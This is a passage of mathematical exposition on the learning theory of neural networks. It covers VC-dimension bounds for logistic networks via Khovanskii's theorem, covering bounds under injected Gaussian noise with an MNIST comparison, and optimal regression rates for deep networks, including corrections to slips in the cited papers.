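If we take e^(−θ), e^(−w₁), …, e^(−w_N) as the parameters, this is a product of integer powers, so the unit's output is a ratio of two polynomials. Multiplying by the denominators turns the sign of the network's output into the sign of a polynomial, and Warren's lemma applies. For inputs between −K and K and at most N inputs per unit, Anthony and Bartlett obtain a VC dimension of at most

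2W log₂(60NK).

For images of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels and one hidden layer of 250 logistic units, this is about 9.2 million. Huang and Li use a similar substitution for other activations built from one exponential, such as t/(1 + e^(−t)), and for multiclass classification.

The trick fails for a second hidden layer because that layer's inputs are the outputs of logistic units. These outputs are not integers and change with the weights, so the exponentials no longer turn into polynomials.

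### Counting solutions of equations with exponentials

Macintyre and Sontag proved in 1993, with methods from mathematical logic, that the VC dimension of a logistic network is finite at any depth. Karpinski and Macintyre found an explicit bound in 1997. They noticed that the cell-counting argument behind Warren's lemma does not need polynomials. For each sample point, the parameter values at which the output unit's weighted sum is 0 form a surface in W-dimensional space. If the intersection of any W or fewer of these surfaces has at most B connected pieces, in general position, then

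Π(m) ≤ B·(em/W)^W.

Bézout's theorem gives B for polynomials. For logistic networks, Karpinski and Macintyre took B from a theorem Khovanskii had proved for a much larger class of functions.

To apply the theorem, we first remove the nesting of the layers. For each hidden unit, we introduce the variables u, its weighted sum, and z = e^(−u). The unit's output is then 1/(1 + z), and the weighted sum of a unit in the next layer is a bias plus a sum of terms w/(1 + z). Multiplying by the denominators, which are never 0, turns this relation into a polynomial equation. The parameters determine all the new variables, so the number of connected pieces stays the same. Every exponential has a single variable in its exponent, however deep the network is.

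Each surface belongs to a different sample point and needs its own copies of u and z for every hidden unit, so an intersection of W surfaces involves about WU exponentials.

Lotz and Natarajan (2026), in *Khovanskiĭ's Bézout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions*, give a self-contained proof of the theorem. A Pfaffian chain is a list of functions q₁, …, q_s in which the derivatives of each function are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the earlier functions. The exponential forms a chain of length 1, since it is its own derivative, and so does the logistic function, since σ′ = σ − σ². Take n equations in n unknowns whose left-hand sides are polynomials of degrees β₁, …, βₙ in the unknowns and the functions of the chain. The number of nondegenerate solutions is at most

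2^(s(s−1)/2) · β₁⋯βₙ · (β₁ + … + βₙ − n + min(k, s)·α + 1)^s,

where α is the largest degree in the formulas for the derivatives and k is the number of unknowns that the chain depends on. Without a chain, s is 0 and this is Bézout's bound β₁⋯βₙ.

The proof uses a version of Rolle's theorem to remove the functions in the chain one at a time. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function. In one dimension, consider the equation P(x) = e^x for a polynomial P of degree β. Its solutions are the zeros of P(x)e^(−x) − 1, whose derivative is (P′(x) − P(x))·e^(−x). The exponential factor never vanishes, so the zeros of the derivative are the solutions of the polynomial equation P′(x) − P(x) = 0. There are at most β of these, so the original equation has at most β + 1 solutions.

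In the general case, the steps are as follows:

1. Replace the last function q_s by a new variable y and add the equation y = q_s(x). The original n equations now define a curve in n + 1 dimensions, and the solutions are the points where it crosses the surface y = q_s(x).
2. Between two consecutive crossings, a certain determinant of derivatives changes sign. The number of crossings is therefore at most the number of points on the curve where this determinant equals a suitable small constant.
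3. Because q_s belongs to a Pfaffian chain, we can write the determinant without q_s, using only y and the earlier functions. The new system has one more equation but one function fewer.

The degree of the new equation is roughly the sum of the old degrees, so adding this equation roughly doubles the sum. The bound raises this sum to the power s − 1, so the doubling contributes a factor of 2^(s−1). The next step contributes 2^(s−2), and so on, and the product of these factors is 2^(s(s−1)/2). A final argument extends the bound from isolated solutions to connected pieces by finding a system of equations with at least one solution for each piece.

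With s of order WU, Anthony and Bartlett derive

Π(m) ≤ 2^((WU)²/2) · (18WU²)^(5WU) · (em/W)^W,

and hence a VC dimension of at most

(WU)² + 11WU·log₂(18WU²).

In the example network, WU is about 2.4 × 10⁸. The first term of the bound is about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ and the second is about 10¹¹. The simplification in the last step doubles the first term, since solving the previous inequality directly gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁶.

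Shattering V points takes at least 2^V different parameter settings, so a VC dimension of 5.8 × 10¹⁶ would require about 180 billion bits per parameter. If the network stores each parameter in 32 bits, its VC dimension is at most 32W, or about 10.3 million, whatever the activation. Karpinski and Macintyre's bound is therefore informative only for parameters of practically unlimited precision.

The same reasoning applies to any program that uses exponentials as well as arithmetic and comparisons. Anthony and Bartlett bound the VC dimension of such a program with W parameters and t steps by t²W(W + 19 log₂(9W)). The bound covers networks of Gaussian units and networks that mix the predictions of several smaller ones. *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) applies Khovanskii's theorem to a different learning problem, where the same kind of factor appears, 2^(Wq(Wq−1)/2)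 for W parameters and a chain of length q.

Finiteness alone does not require a Pfaffian activation. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) extends finiteness to every network definable in an o-minimal structure. These structures are families of sets that share the main finiteness properties of sets defined by polynomials. For instance, every subset of the real line in such a family is a finite union of points and intervals. This rules out the sine on the whole line, which has infinitely many isolated zeros.

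### The gap for logistic networks

The best lower bound is of order W². Koiran and Sontag proved it in 1997 by showing that logistic networks can also extract binary digits. The digit-reading network needs threshold units, which steep logistic units can replace, and linear units. For a linear unit we use the logistic function near 0, where its slope is 1/4:

4M·(σ(v/M) − 1/2) → v as M → ∞.

On a finite set of inputs, a large enough M keeps every label correct. Anthony and Bartlett's version gives logistic networks that shatter ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋ points whenever W ≥ 10L − 14. With the example's W, that is 322,000 points for four layers and about 2.6 billion for 32,201 layers. In networks this deep, the number of units is proportional to W, so the upper bound is of order W⁴ and the lower bound of order W².

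| Hidden units | Order of the upper bound | Upper bound for the example | Largest order that some networks reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log U | 7.1 million | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log W | 19.4 million | WL log(W/L) |
| Logistic | (WU)² | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | W² |

The example network's VC dimension is at least 196,000 in all three rows, so the upper and lower bounds for logistic units differ by a factor of about 300 billion.

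Almost all of the upper bound for logistic units comes from the factor 2^(s(s−1)/2) in Khovanskii's theorem. In *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions*, Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues (2026) constructed equations whose number of solutions grows with α and with the degrees βᵢ as fast as the theorem allows, but they consider the theorem's dependence on the chain length s "likely far from optimal". Even for small s, known examples have far fewer solutions than the bound permits. The equation P(x) = e^x with P of degree 2 has at most three solutions, while the theorem allows six. If someone could replace the factor with one that grows like s^s, the VC bound would fall to order WU log(WU). The second term of the present bound is of that order, which suggests about 10¹¹ for the example network.

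Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, remove the factor in a special case of a related problem. They study the decision boundary of a single network, the set of inputs where its classification changes. For a network with h logistic units, the general theorem gives a bound with the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2). If the network has only one hidden layer and that layer's weights are rational, a substitution like the one for integer inputs makes the equations polynomial, and the bound grows only as a power of the width. They conjecture an extension to deeper networks. However, the result fixes the weights and varies the input, which is the reverse of what a bound on the VC dimension requires.

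The gap also matters for circuit complexity, the study of how many units a network needs to compute a given Boolean function. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) considers the selection function, which takes n data bits and an address and returns the bit at that address. Koiran's lower bound follows from the VC dimension. Suppose a network with G logistic units computes the selection function. For fixed data, the n bits add a constant to each unit's weighted sum, so they act as G adjustable biases. As the data vary, the network produces all 2^n labelings of the n addresses. A class with G parameters and G units therefore shatters n points. The bound (WU)² then implies that n is at most of order G⁴, so the network needs at least on the order of n^(1/4) units.

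The best construction uses about √n units. An upper bound of order WU on the VC dimension would raise the lower bound from n^(1/4) to √n, matching the construction. In November 2026, n^(1/4) was still the best lower bound for networks of any depth. For networks with one hidden layer, the new paper uses the same argument to get a lower bound of n/log n, which is nearly optimal. This case is easier because the addresses are discrete, so the much smaller VC bound for integer inputs applies. For real inputs, Huang and Li's 2025 table still lists the square of width times W as the upper bound, even with one hidden layer.

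Logistic units do have some extra power. The same 2026 paper constructs a logistic network with about √(n log n) units that computes whether two n-bit strings have an odd number of 1s in common. ReLU networks need at least on the order of n/log n units for this task, and threshold networks at least on the order of n. Treating one string as a set of biases, as before, shows only that a logistic network with G parameters can shatter about G²/log G points. This is slightly fewer than digit extraction achieves, so the construction gives no reason to expect a VC dimension above order W².

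## Adding noise between layers when the weights are unbounded

For deep logistic networks with arbitrary real weights, we have only a VC bound of order (WU)². The much smaller covers of earlier sections need bounded weights after the first layer. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani avoid this requirement by adding independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to the output of every unit. The network's output is now random, and the function to be learned is its average over the noise. In this section, σ always refers to the noise, and φ is the activation.

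### Total variation distance

To cover random functions, we need a distance between random outputs. The total variation distance between two random quantities a and b is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

d(a, b) = max over sets S of |P(a ∈ S) − P(b ∈ S)|.

It lies between 0 and 1. If a and b have densities, it is half the integral of the absolute difference between them.

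Without noise, this distance is useless for covers. The fixed numbers 0.500 and 0.501 are at distance 1, because the set S = {0.500} contains one of them and not the other. Gaussian noise makes them hard to tell apart. If we add noise to two fixed vectors u and v, then

d(u + noise, v + noise) ≤ ‖u − v‖/(2σ).

With σ = 0.1, the two numbers are at distance at most 0.005.

The advantage of total variation is that no later layer can increase it. For any function h, the event h(a) ∈ S is the same as the event that a lies in the set of points that h maps into S. Every event about h(a) and h(b) is therefore already an event about a and b, and

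d(h(a), h(b)) ≤ d(a, b).

This is the data processing inequality. It also holds if h adds independent noise. h doesn't need a finite Lipschitz constant and can even be a step function. In the earlier example, a step function turned tiny shifts of its input into all 2^m labelings. With noise of σ = 0.1 added to that input, shifts of at most 0.001 change the probability that the step function outputs 1 by at most 0.005.

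### From an ordinary cover to a total variation cover and back

The method converts an ordinary cover of the first layer into a total variation cover, composes the layers in total variation, and converts the result back.

Suppose a set of functions covers a layer at scale ε in Euclidean distance. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the layer and to these functions, the noisy functions cover the noisy layer at scale ε/(2σ) in total variation, by the inequality for Gaussians. Smaller noise therefore requires a finer Euclidean cover to reach the same scale in total variation.

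**Composing layers.** Let F and H be classes of random functions, and let f* be a stand-in for f within ε in total variation at every sample point. If h* is a stand-in for h, the triangle inequality gives

d(h(f(x)), h*(f*(x))) ≤ d(h(f(x)), h(f*(x))) + d(h(f*(x)), h*(f*(x))).

The first term is at most ε by the data processing inequality. The second is at most ν if h* is within ν of h on the random inputs f*(x₁), …, f*(xₘ). If N₁ functions cover F, at most mN₁ such inputs occur, so

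N(ε + ν, H∘F, m) ≤ N₁ · N(ν, H, mN₁).

This is Lemma 18 of the paper. It has the same form as the bound for inner classes with finitely many values. In the Lipschitz version, the outer layer multiplied the error ε by λ, but here the errors only add.

Theorem 17 converts a total variation cover of the noisy network into an ordinary cover of the averaged network. If two random outputs in [0, 1] are at total variation distance ε, their distributions agree except on a share ε of the probability, so their means differ by at most ε. For K outputs, the Euclidean distance between the means is at most ε√K, so a total variation cover at scale ε gives an ordinary cover at scale ε√K.

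### Covers that work for random inputs

The first layer receives fixed sample points, so a cover on the sample is enough. A later layer receives random inputs whose distribution depends on the weights below it, so its cover must work for every distribution those weights can produce.

Noise on the layer's output alone does not give such a cover. Take two threshold units on the real line with thresholds a < b. For an input between a and b, one unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 1, and small output noise leaves these values almost perfectly distinguishable. Steep logistic units behave the same way. But if the input also carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy input falls between a and b with probability at most 0.4(b − a)/σ, whatever its distribution before the noise. Units with nearby thresholds then have similar output distributions on every input, so a finite grid of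 thresholds suffices.

Theorem 25 extends this to a whole layer of p logistic units with d inputs between 0 and 1 and no biases. Let v be a unit's weight vector and z its noisy input. The proof has four steps:

1. Approximate the distribution of z by a mixture of finitely many Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means in a bounded cube. The mixture may need an enormous number of components, but this number does not enter the bound. The cover consists of weight vectors, and the mixture serves only to check how close their outputs are.
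2. For weight vectors up to some length R, use a grid of directions and lengths. The input z is rarely long, so a small change in v makes only a small change in v·z and in φ(v·z).
3. For longer weight vectors, use only the grid of directions. The noise in z gives v·z a standard deviation of at least σR, so v·z is rarely close to 0. Away from 0, the unit's output is almost exactly 0 or 1, and a long vector in nearly the same direction gives nearly the same output.
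4. The outputs of a layer and its stand-in are now close on average in ordinary distance. Noise on the output converts this into closeness in total variation, with the factor 1/(2σ) as before.

The resulting bound for all noisy inputs at once is

N(ε) ≤ ( 30 d^(5/2) · (ln(5d/(εσ)))^(3/2) / (ε^(3/2)σ²) )^(p(d+1)).

The weights can be arbitrarily large. Large weights were the difficult case without noise, but with noise they are the easier case, because only the direction of a weight vector matters once its length exceeds R.

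Step 3 of the preprint's proof contains a mistake. It bounds the probability that v·z is within u of 0 by a multiple of u/(σR²), but for a Gaussian with standard deviation σR the bound should be a multiple of u/(σR). The limit R must therefore be larger, and the expression in the brackets grows like d³/(ε²σ³) instead of d^(5/2)/(ε^(3/2)σ²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The order of the bound on ln N does not change, because it depends on this expression only through its logarithm.

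### The bound for a deep network

For a network with L layers and K outputs, Theorem 27 splits the allowed error equally among the layers. The covering number of the averaged network at scale ε is at most N₁·N₂⋯N_L. N₁ is the ordinary covering number of the first layer on the sample at scale 2σε/(L√K), and each later Nᵢ is the total variation covering number of layer i at scale ε/(L√K).

Theorem 17 assumes bounded outputs, but the network in Theorem 27 also adds unbounded Gaussian noise to its last layer. We can fix this by omitting the last layer's noise, which has mean 0, so the average outputs stay the same. The proof of Theorem 25 already shows that, before any output noise is added, replacing the last layer's weights with grid values changes its average output only slightly.

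Corollary 28 inserts the bounds for the separate layers. With kᵢ units in layer i,

ln N(ε) ≤ dk₁ · ln( emL√K/(2εσ) ) + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢ₋₁ · ln( 30(L√K)^(3/2) kᵢ₋₁^(5/2) Λᵢ^(3/2) / (ε^(3/2)σ²) ), i = 2, …, L,

where Λᵢ = ln(5L√K·kᵢ₋₁/(εσ)). The corollary uses kᵢkᵢ₋₁ where Theorem 25 gives kᵢ(kᵢ₋₁ + 1), a difference of less than half a percent for layers of 250 units. Like the covers for bounded weights, the bound is the number of weights times a logarithm, with 1/σ in place of the limit on the weights.

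We can also combine the two methods in one network. We can cover the first few layers in any ordinary way, for example by a norm bound if their weights are small, and use noise only from there on.

When the weights are bounded, adding noise gives essentially no improvement over the grid bound. If V and C are the weight limit and Lipschitz constant from that bound, and CV > 1, then noise of size σ changes the output by at most roughly (CV)^(L−1)σ. To keep the averaged network within ε of the original, we need σ to be about ε/(CV)^(L−1). Then ln(1/σ) is about L ln(CV) + ln(1/ε), which is the same as the depth term in the grid bound.

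With very large weights, the averaged network can be a completely different function from the original. Theorem 25 holds for every bounded, monotone activation with a finite Lipschitz constant, including the activation s, for which a network with two hidden units has infinite VC dimension. The construction for s relied on weighted sums as small as 8 × 10^(−26). With σ = 0.01, the noise makes such a sum almost equally likely to be positive or negative, so the averaged network no longer produces the labeling. The theorem therefore does not bound the complexity of the network without noise, and for s no such bound exists.

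### Comparing five bounds on handwritten digits

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compare their bound with four others on MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. They use 59,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The baseline network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 250 units and ten outputs. The other networks have either two, four or five hidden layers of 250 units, or three hidden layers of 64 to 1,500 units. The activation φ is the logistic function minus 1/2, because the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues requires φ(0) = 0.

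They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. They used a ramp loss for the bounds, which is 0 when the margin for the correct class is at least 0.1, rises linearly to 1 as the margin falls to 0, and stays at 1 for misclassified images. They estimated the averaged network by running the noisy one 50 times on each input.

All five bounds are vacuous at the actual sample size, so the comparison asks how large the sample would have to be. The measure, called NVAC, is the smallest sample size at which the training loss plus the generalisation bound is at most 1, if the sample consists of repeated copies of the training set. Dudley's entropy integral leads to the estimate

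m = 36 ln N(ε)/ε², with ε = (1 − training loss)/10,

where N refers to the network combined with the ramp loss. Reaching this sample size guarantees only that the error rate is below 100%.

In the paper's comparison, the noise-based bound needs the fewest examples at every depth and width. The bound from repeated sampling needs so many that the main plots leave it out. To see the scale, we can evaluate the paper's formulas for the baseline network with a training loss of 0 and V = 220, the value implied by the norms the paper gives for its widest network.

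| Bound | ln N | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise between layers, σ = 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bounded weights (Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 14.5) | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 7.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Pseudo-dimension of logistic networks | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.4 × 10²² |
| Repeated sampling | about 10⁷⁷ | about 10⁸⁰ |

Correcting the slip in Theorem 25 raises the first sample size from 42 billion to about 48 billion. Even the best bound requires more than 700,000 times as many images as the training set has.

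The fifth bound, the spectral one, depends on the norms of the trained matrices. For the network with three hidden layers of 1,500 units, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani find that the product of norms contributes a factor of about 10⁹ to ln N and the accuracy contributes a factor of about 4 × 10⁴. These two factors alone multiply to about 4 × 10¹³, while the total ln N in the noise-based bound is about 2.4 × 10⁸ for the same network at σ = 0.1. Both norm-based bounds did worse than the three that depend mainly on the size of the network.

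The authors expected norm bounds to do better on networks with so many parameters. The paper gives the widest network about 5 × 10⁹ parameters, apparently a misprint, since its layer sizes give 5.7 million. The result is less surprising with the correct number, because a bound that grows with the number of weights is then much smaller, and nothing in the training kept the norms small.

### Why noise of size 10^(−240) is enough

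Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani report that their bound is still tighter than the other four with noise as small as σ ≈ 10^(−240). The noise can be this small because σ enters ln N only through its logarithm. In Corollary 28, dividing σ by 10 adds 2.3 to ln N for each first-layer weight and 4.6 for each later weight. Going from σ = 0.1 to 10^(−240) therefore multiplies the required sample size by only about 22.

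With the values used for the table, the lead ends at a noise level near 10^(−188) under the printed formulas and near 10^(−145) once the power of σ is corrected. Both are extremely small amounts of noise.

Most of this room comes from the way the comparison treats the ten outputs. The closest competitor, the bound for bounded weights, was proved for networks with one output. The comparison extends it to ten outputs by covering ten separate networks and multiplying the covers, which counts the shared hidden layers ten times. A single grid can cover all the outputs at once, because the error recursion for bounded weights tracks the largest error over all units in a layer. Counting each weight once lowers the number of examples this bound requires from 740 billion to about 72 billion. The corrected noise-based bound then requires fewer examples only when σ is above about 10^(−6).

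Noise of size 10^(−240) also has no effect in standard 64-bit arithmetic, where adding it to 0.5 gives exactly 0.5. The noisy network then computes the same outputs as the ordinary one, so in practice the bound applies to the ordinary network too. But finite precision gives a smaller bound. With 32 bits for each of the network's 323,500 weights, ln N is at most 7.2 million, which is less than the noise-based bound at σ = 0.1. The theorem is therefore more useful as a general way to combine layers with real-valued weights than as a source of numerical bounds.

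Even with larger noise (σ = 0.2), accuracy on the training and test images was almost unchanged after averaging over 1,000 runs. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani call these experiments preliminary and treat them mostly as a sanity check.

### Recurrent networks and unbounded activations

A recurrent network reads a sequence of T inputs one at a time. At each step it applies the same function f to the new input and its previous output. We can unfold it into a network with T copies of f, but a bound that treats the copies as separate layers grows at least linearly with T.

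Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, show that noise nearly removes this dependence. For recurrent networks of sigmoid units with W unbounded weights, they prove that a sample size of order

W · ln(T/σ)/ε²

is enough, up to further logarithms and a term for the confidence level. Without noise, some architectures need at least on the order of WT/ε² examples. For W = 10,000, T = 1,000 and σ = 10^(−6), WT is 10 million and W ln(T/σ) is about 207,000. Doubling the length of the sequence adds another 10 million to the first number and about 6,900 to the second.

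The proof uses the fact that f is the same at every step. Suppose f* is within ε/T of f in total variation for every random input. Each step then adds at most ε/T to the distance between the two networks, and earlier errors don't grow, by the data processing inequality. After T steps, the distance is at most ε. One cover of f at scale ε/T therefore covers the whole recurrent network, and since ln N depends only logarithmically on the scale, it also depends only logarithmically on T. The cover must work for all inputs, like the one in Theorem 25, because the same f* has to approximate f at every step.

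The lower bound is based on Koiran and Sontag's result on classification errors. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani extend it to the ramp loss by multiplying the weights that feed the final output by a large factor, so that almost every output clears the margin. This again relies on unbounded weights.

They argue that the logarithmic dependence is more realistic, since σ can be smaller than a computer's precision. Counting functions at finite precision leads to the same conclusion more directly, because the count does not depend on the sequence length. Shattering on the order of WT points requires on the order of T bits per weight, so the lower bound applies only if the precision grows with the sequence length.

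Both papers require bounded activations. The covering proof for large weights relies on each unit's output leveling off, so that only the direction of its weight vector matters. The output of a ReLU unit keeps growing with the length of its weight vector, so a grid of directions is not enough. The approximation by Gaussian mixtures also assumes that the previous layer's outputs lie in a bounded cube. In 2023, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani described the extension to ReLU and other unbounded activations as an open question.

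## What the bounds say about regression rates and about trained networks

In regression, we can write the approximation error of a network class and the gap between training and expected error as functions of the network's size. Choosing the size that balances the two gives learning rates that no method can improve on in the worst case. For large classifiers, the same kind of bound is usually vacuous.

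### Balancing two errors

Let μ(x) be the regression function, the mean label at input x, and let all labels lie in [−M, M]. For any function f,

er(f) − er(μ) = the mean of (f(x) − μ(x))²,

because the deviation of a label from μ(x) averages to zero at each x. We call this quantity the excess error. Lin studies the network f̂ in the class Φ that has the lowest training error, with its output clipped to [−M, M]. For comparison, let g be the network in Φ that multiplies each cube detector by the value of μ at the centre of its cube. Then

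er(f̂) − er(μ) ≤ [er(g) − er(μ)] + [êr(g) − er(g)] + [er(f̂) − êr(f̂)].

To prove this, we add and subtract the two training errors. The leftover term êr(f̂) − êr(g) is at most 0, because f̂ minimises the training error and clipping cannot raise it.

The first bracket is the approximation error. If |μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ c‖x − x′‖^r with 0 < r ≤ 1, this error is of order n^(−2r), where n is the number of cubes along each side. The second bracket involves a single network chosen without looking at the data, so it can be bounded without a cover. Bounding the third requires a cover because f̂ depends on the sample.

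Hoeffding's inequality would bound the third bracket by order √(ln N/m). For the squared loss, we can do better by comparing each f with μ. The difference between their losses on one example is

Z = (f(x) − y)² − (μ(x) − y)² = (f(x) − μ(x))·(f(x) + μ(x) − 2y).

The last factor is at most 4M in absolute value, so the variance of Z is at most 16M² times the mean of Z, which is the excess error of f. When f is close to μ, the difference between their losses therefore varies little. Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the variance, then bounds the gap by half the excess error plus a term of order M² ln N/m. Subtracting half the excess error from both sides leaves an estimation error of order ln N/m. The training error of μ appears in both the second and third brackets and cancels.

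For Φ, ln N is of order n^d, up to a logarithm. Lin takes this from the sup-norm statement of Proposition 3. With the repaired version, a similar inequality for uniform covering numbers in the book by Györfi and colleagues gives the same rate. The excess error is then of order

n^(−2r) + n^d/m.

More cubes reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when n = m^(1/(2r+d)), and both are then m^(−2r/(2r+d)).

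This is Lin's Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most

C · m^(−2r/(2r+d)) · ln(ABΓm) · ln(2/δ),

where A, B and Γ are the limits on the weights and C does not depend on m or δ. The theorem prints n = m^(d/(2s+d)), but the proof uses m^(1/(2s+d)), with s in place of r. For a million examples, d = 2 and r = 1, the correct choice is n = 31. The network then has 961 outer units, and both errors are about 0.001. The printed exponent, with s read as r, would give n = 1,000 and a million outer units, one for each training example.

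No method can guarantee a better rate for all such functions. Suppose μ has a small bump, either up or down, in each of the n^d cubes. The condition on μ allows bumps of height order n^(−r). If the inputs are spread evenly, each cube contains about m/n^d examples. With label noise of constant size, the average of their labels has a random error of order √(n^d/m). At n = m^(1/(2r+d)), this error is as large as the bump height, so every method gets the direction wrong for a constant fraction of the bumps and has a squared error of order n^(−2r).

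The rate does not determine the constant in front of it. With d = 2, r = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the constants in Lin's proof keep the bound above 4, the largest possible excess error, until m reaches about 450 billion.

### Functions that vanish on most of the input space

Lin's Theorem 2 assumes in addition that μ is 0 outside s of the N^d cubes of side 1/N. If the inputs do not concentrate on those cubes, the approximation error shrinks by a factor of about s/N^d, because the detectors elsewhere have weight 0 and make almost no error. The estimation error is still n^d/m. Balancing the two gives n = (ms/N^d)^(1/(2r+d)) and an excess error of order

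m^(−2r/(2r+d)) · (s/N^d)^(d/(2r+d)),

up to the same logarithms. The printed choice of n again has d in place of 1 in the exponent.

For d = 2, r = 1, N = 10 and s = 1, the second factor is 0.1. Without the assumption, the same improvement would take 100 times as many examples. But the theorem also requires n ≥ 4N, which here means at least 256 million examples.

The estimation error does not improve because the class still contains all n^d detectors, and f̂ has to learn which of them to switch off. If we knew where μ is nonzero, we could fit only those detectors. Both errors would then shrink by a factor of N^d/s, and the improvement in the example would be a factor of 100 instead of 10.

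Lin also considers a single nonzero cube whose side shrinks as the sample grows, with N = m^(1/(2r+2d)). For d = 2 and r = 1, Lin states a rate of m^(−5/6), but Theorem 2 gives only m^(−2/3), which is still faster than the general rate of m^(−1/2).

Lin presents this result as an advantage of depth over networks with one hidden layer, but the lower bound it beats is for the larger class of functions that can be nonzero anywhere. Lin does not prove that networks with one hidden layer learn the sparse functions more slowly. When smoothness is the only assumption, these networks do about as well as deep ones, since Maiorov proved in 2006 that they achieve the rate m^(−2r/(2r+d)) up to a factor of ln² m.

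### Dimension and smoothness

The rate becomes very slow when there are many inputs. Smoother functions are easier to learn. If μ has smoothness p (bounded derivatives up to order p), the best possible rate is m^(−2p/(2p+d)), as Stone proved in 1982. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an excess error of 0.01 then takes 10^(2 + d/p) examples:

| Number of inputs | Examples needed, p = 1 | Examples needed, p = 5 |
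|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² | 10²² |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁶ | 10¹⁵⁹ |

Lin's networks approximate μ by a constant on each cube, so they cannot benefit from smoothness above 1. Liu and colleagues prove the rate m^(−2p/(2p+d)) ln m for every p > 0, using networks with seven layers and a smooth activation such as the logistic sigmoid. Their networks approximate μ by a polynomial on each cube. If the approximation error is ε before squaring, the squared error of the trained network is at most of order

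ε² + ε^(−d/p) · (ln(1/τ) + ln(1/ε))/m + τ,

where τ is the scale of the cover. Choosing ε = m^(−p/(2p+d)) and τ = ε² gives the rate. This uses the sup-norm cover for bounded weights described earlier.

Six layers are enough for a small average error over the input cube. The seventh makes the error small at every input, so the theorem holds for any input distribution. Earlier proofs often limited the number of nonzero weights, which is hard to enforce in training. Liu and colleagues avoid this limit by dividing the input space in two stages. The network first finds the coarse cell that contains the input, then the input's position within that cell. It uses the same detectors for the fine cells inside every coarse cell, so with K coarse cells along each side, a width of order K^d is enough to distinguish K^(2d) fine cells.

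ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot use all the smoothness of the target function, because they compute piecewise linear functions with a limited number of pieces. For networks with one input, L layers and W parameters, and a target of smoothness p, Liu and colleagues prove that the worst approximation error is at least of order W^(−min(L−1, p)), up to logarithms. With three layers and p = 5, the error cannot fall faster than W^(−2), while smooth activations reach W^(−5). ReLU networks can reach the optimal rate if their depth grows. It is not known whether fixed-depth ReLU networks also need more training examples. In an experiment with two-layer networks and a smooth target, the error fell faster with sample size for tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, than for the ReLU itself. Differences in optimisation might explain part of this.

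The theory can also show that learned features are better than fixed ones. In instrumental variable regression, a hidden factor affects both the input and the outcome, as demand affects both the price of coffee and how much people drink. The wholesale price of beans can serve as an instrument because it changes the retail price independently of demand. Kim and colleagues prove that deep networks reach the optimal rate in this setting under suitable smoothness conditions. If the function to be learned is smooth in some regions and has spikes or jumps in others, every method with fixed features has a strictly worse rate.

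### Rates for networks trained by gradient descent

The theorems of Lin and of Liu and colleagues assume that training finds the network with the lowest training error. Finding it is generally infeasible because the training error is not a convex function of the weights. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest.

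Kohler and Krzyżak proved a rate close to m^(−1/(1+d)) for networks trained in this way, as *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) recounts. If the regression function is a sum of functions that each depend on only d* of the inputs, d* replaces d in the rate. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) extended the analysis to general smoothness and obtained a rate that is optimal except for an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. In August 2026, Kohler and colleagues reduced this loss to a power of ln m.

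They use the randomly pruned logistic networks described earlier, with all output weights starting at 0. The proof handles three errors at once:

1. **Approximation.** The network is so wide that its random hidden units almost certainly include close copies of the units in a good approximating network. Changing only the output weights is then enough to approximate μ. By spreading each output weight over many copies, we can make the total change as small as we like. Let w* be the resulting weights and w⁰ the starting weights.
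2. **Optimisation.** The step sizes sum to at least 1, and none exceeds 1/m. The final training error is then at most êr(w*) + (5βC + 1/2)·‖w* − w⁰‖² + êr(w⁰)/m, where β limits the labels and C limits how fast the network's gradient changes. For a wide enough network, the middle term is negligible.
3. **Estimation.** The step sizes sum to at most 2, and each step lowers the training error by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights move a total distance of at most 2√êr(w⁰). They therefore stay bounded, and the cover by Taylor polynomials applies.

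The number of cubes in that cover grows like R^d, where R is the limit on the first-layer weights. Kohler and colleagues let R grow like m^(1/(2p+d)), up to a logarithm. This makes R^d/m of order m^(−2p/(2p+d)), the same balance as in Lin's theorem, with R in the role of n.

The guarantee does not depend on gradient descent improving the hidden layers, because random hidden units already suffice when the layers are enormously wide. For d = 2, p = 1 and two hidden layers, the theorem requires more than m^1738 units per layer. The error bound also contains the factor (ln m)^19, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a million examples.

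The method itself works with networks of ordinary size. Kohler and colleagues tested it on a regression problem with one input, using 2,000 units per layer. With 100 noisy examples, its median squared error was 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for a standard network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline, a classical method for such problems. With 400 examples, the errors were 0.0035, 0.0037 and 0.0033, respectively.

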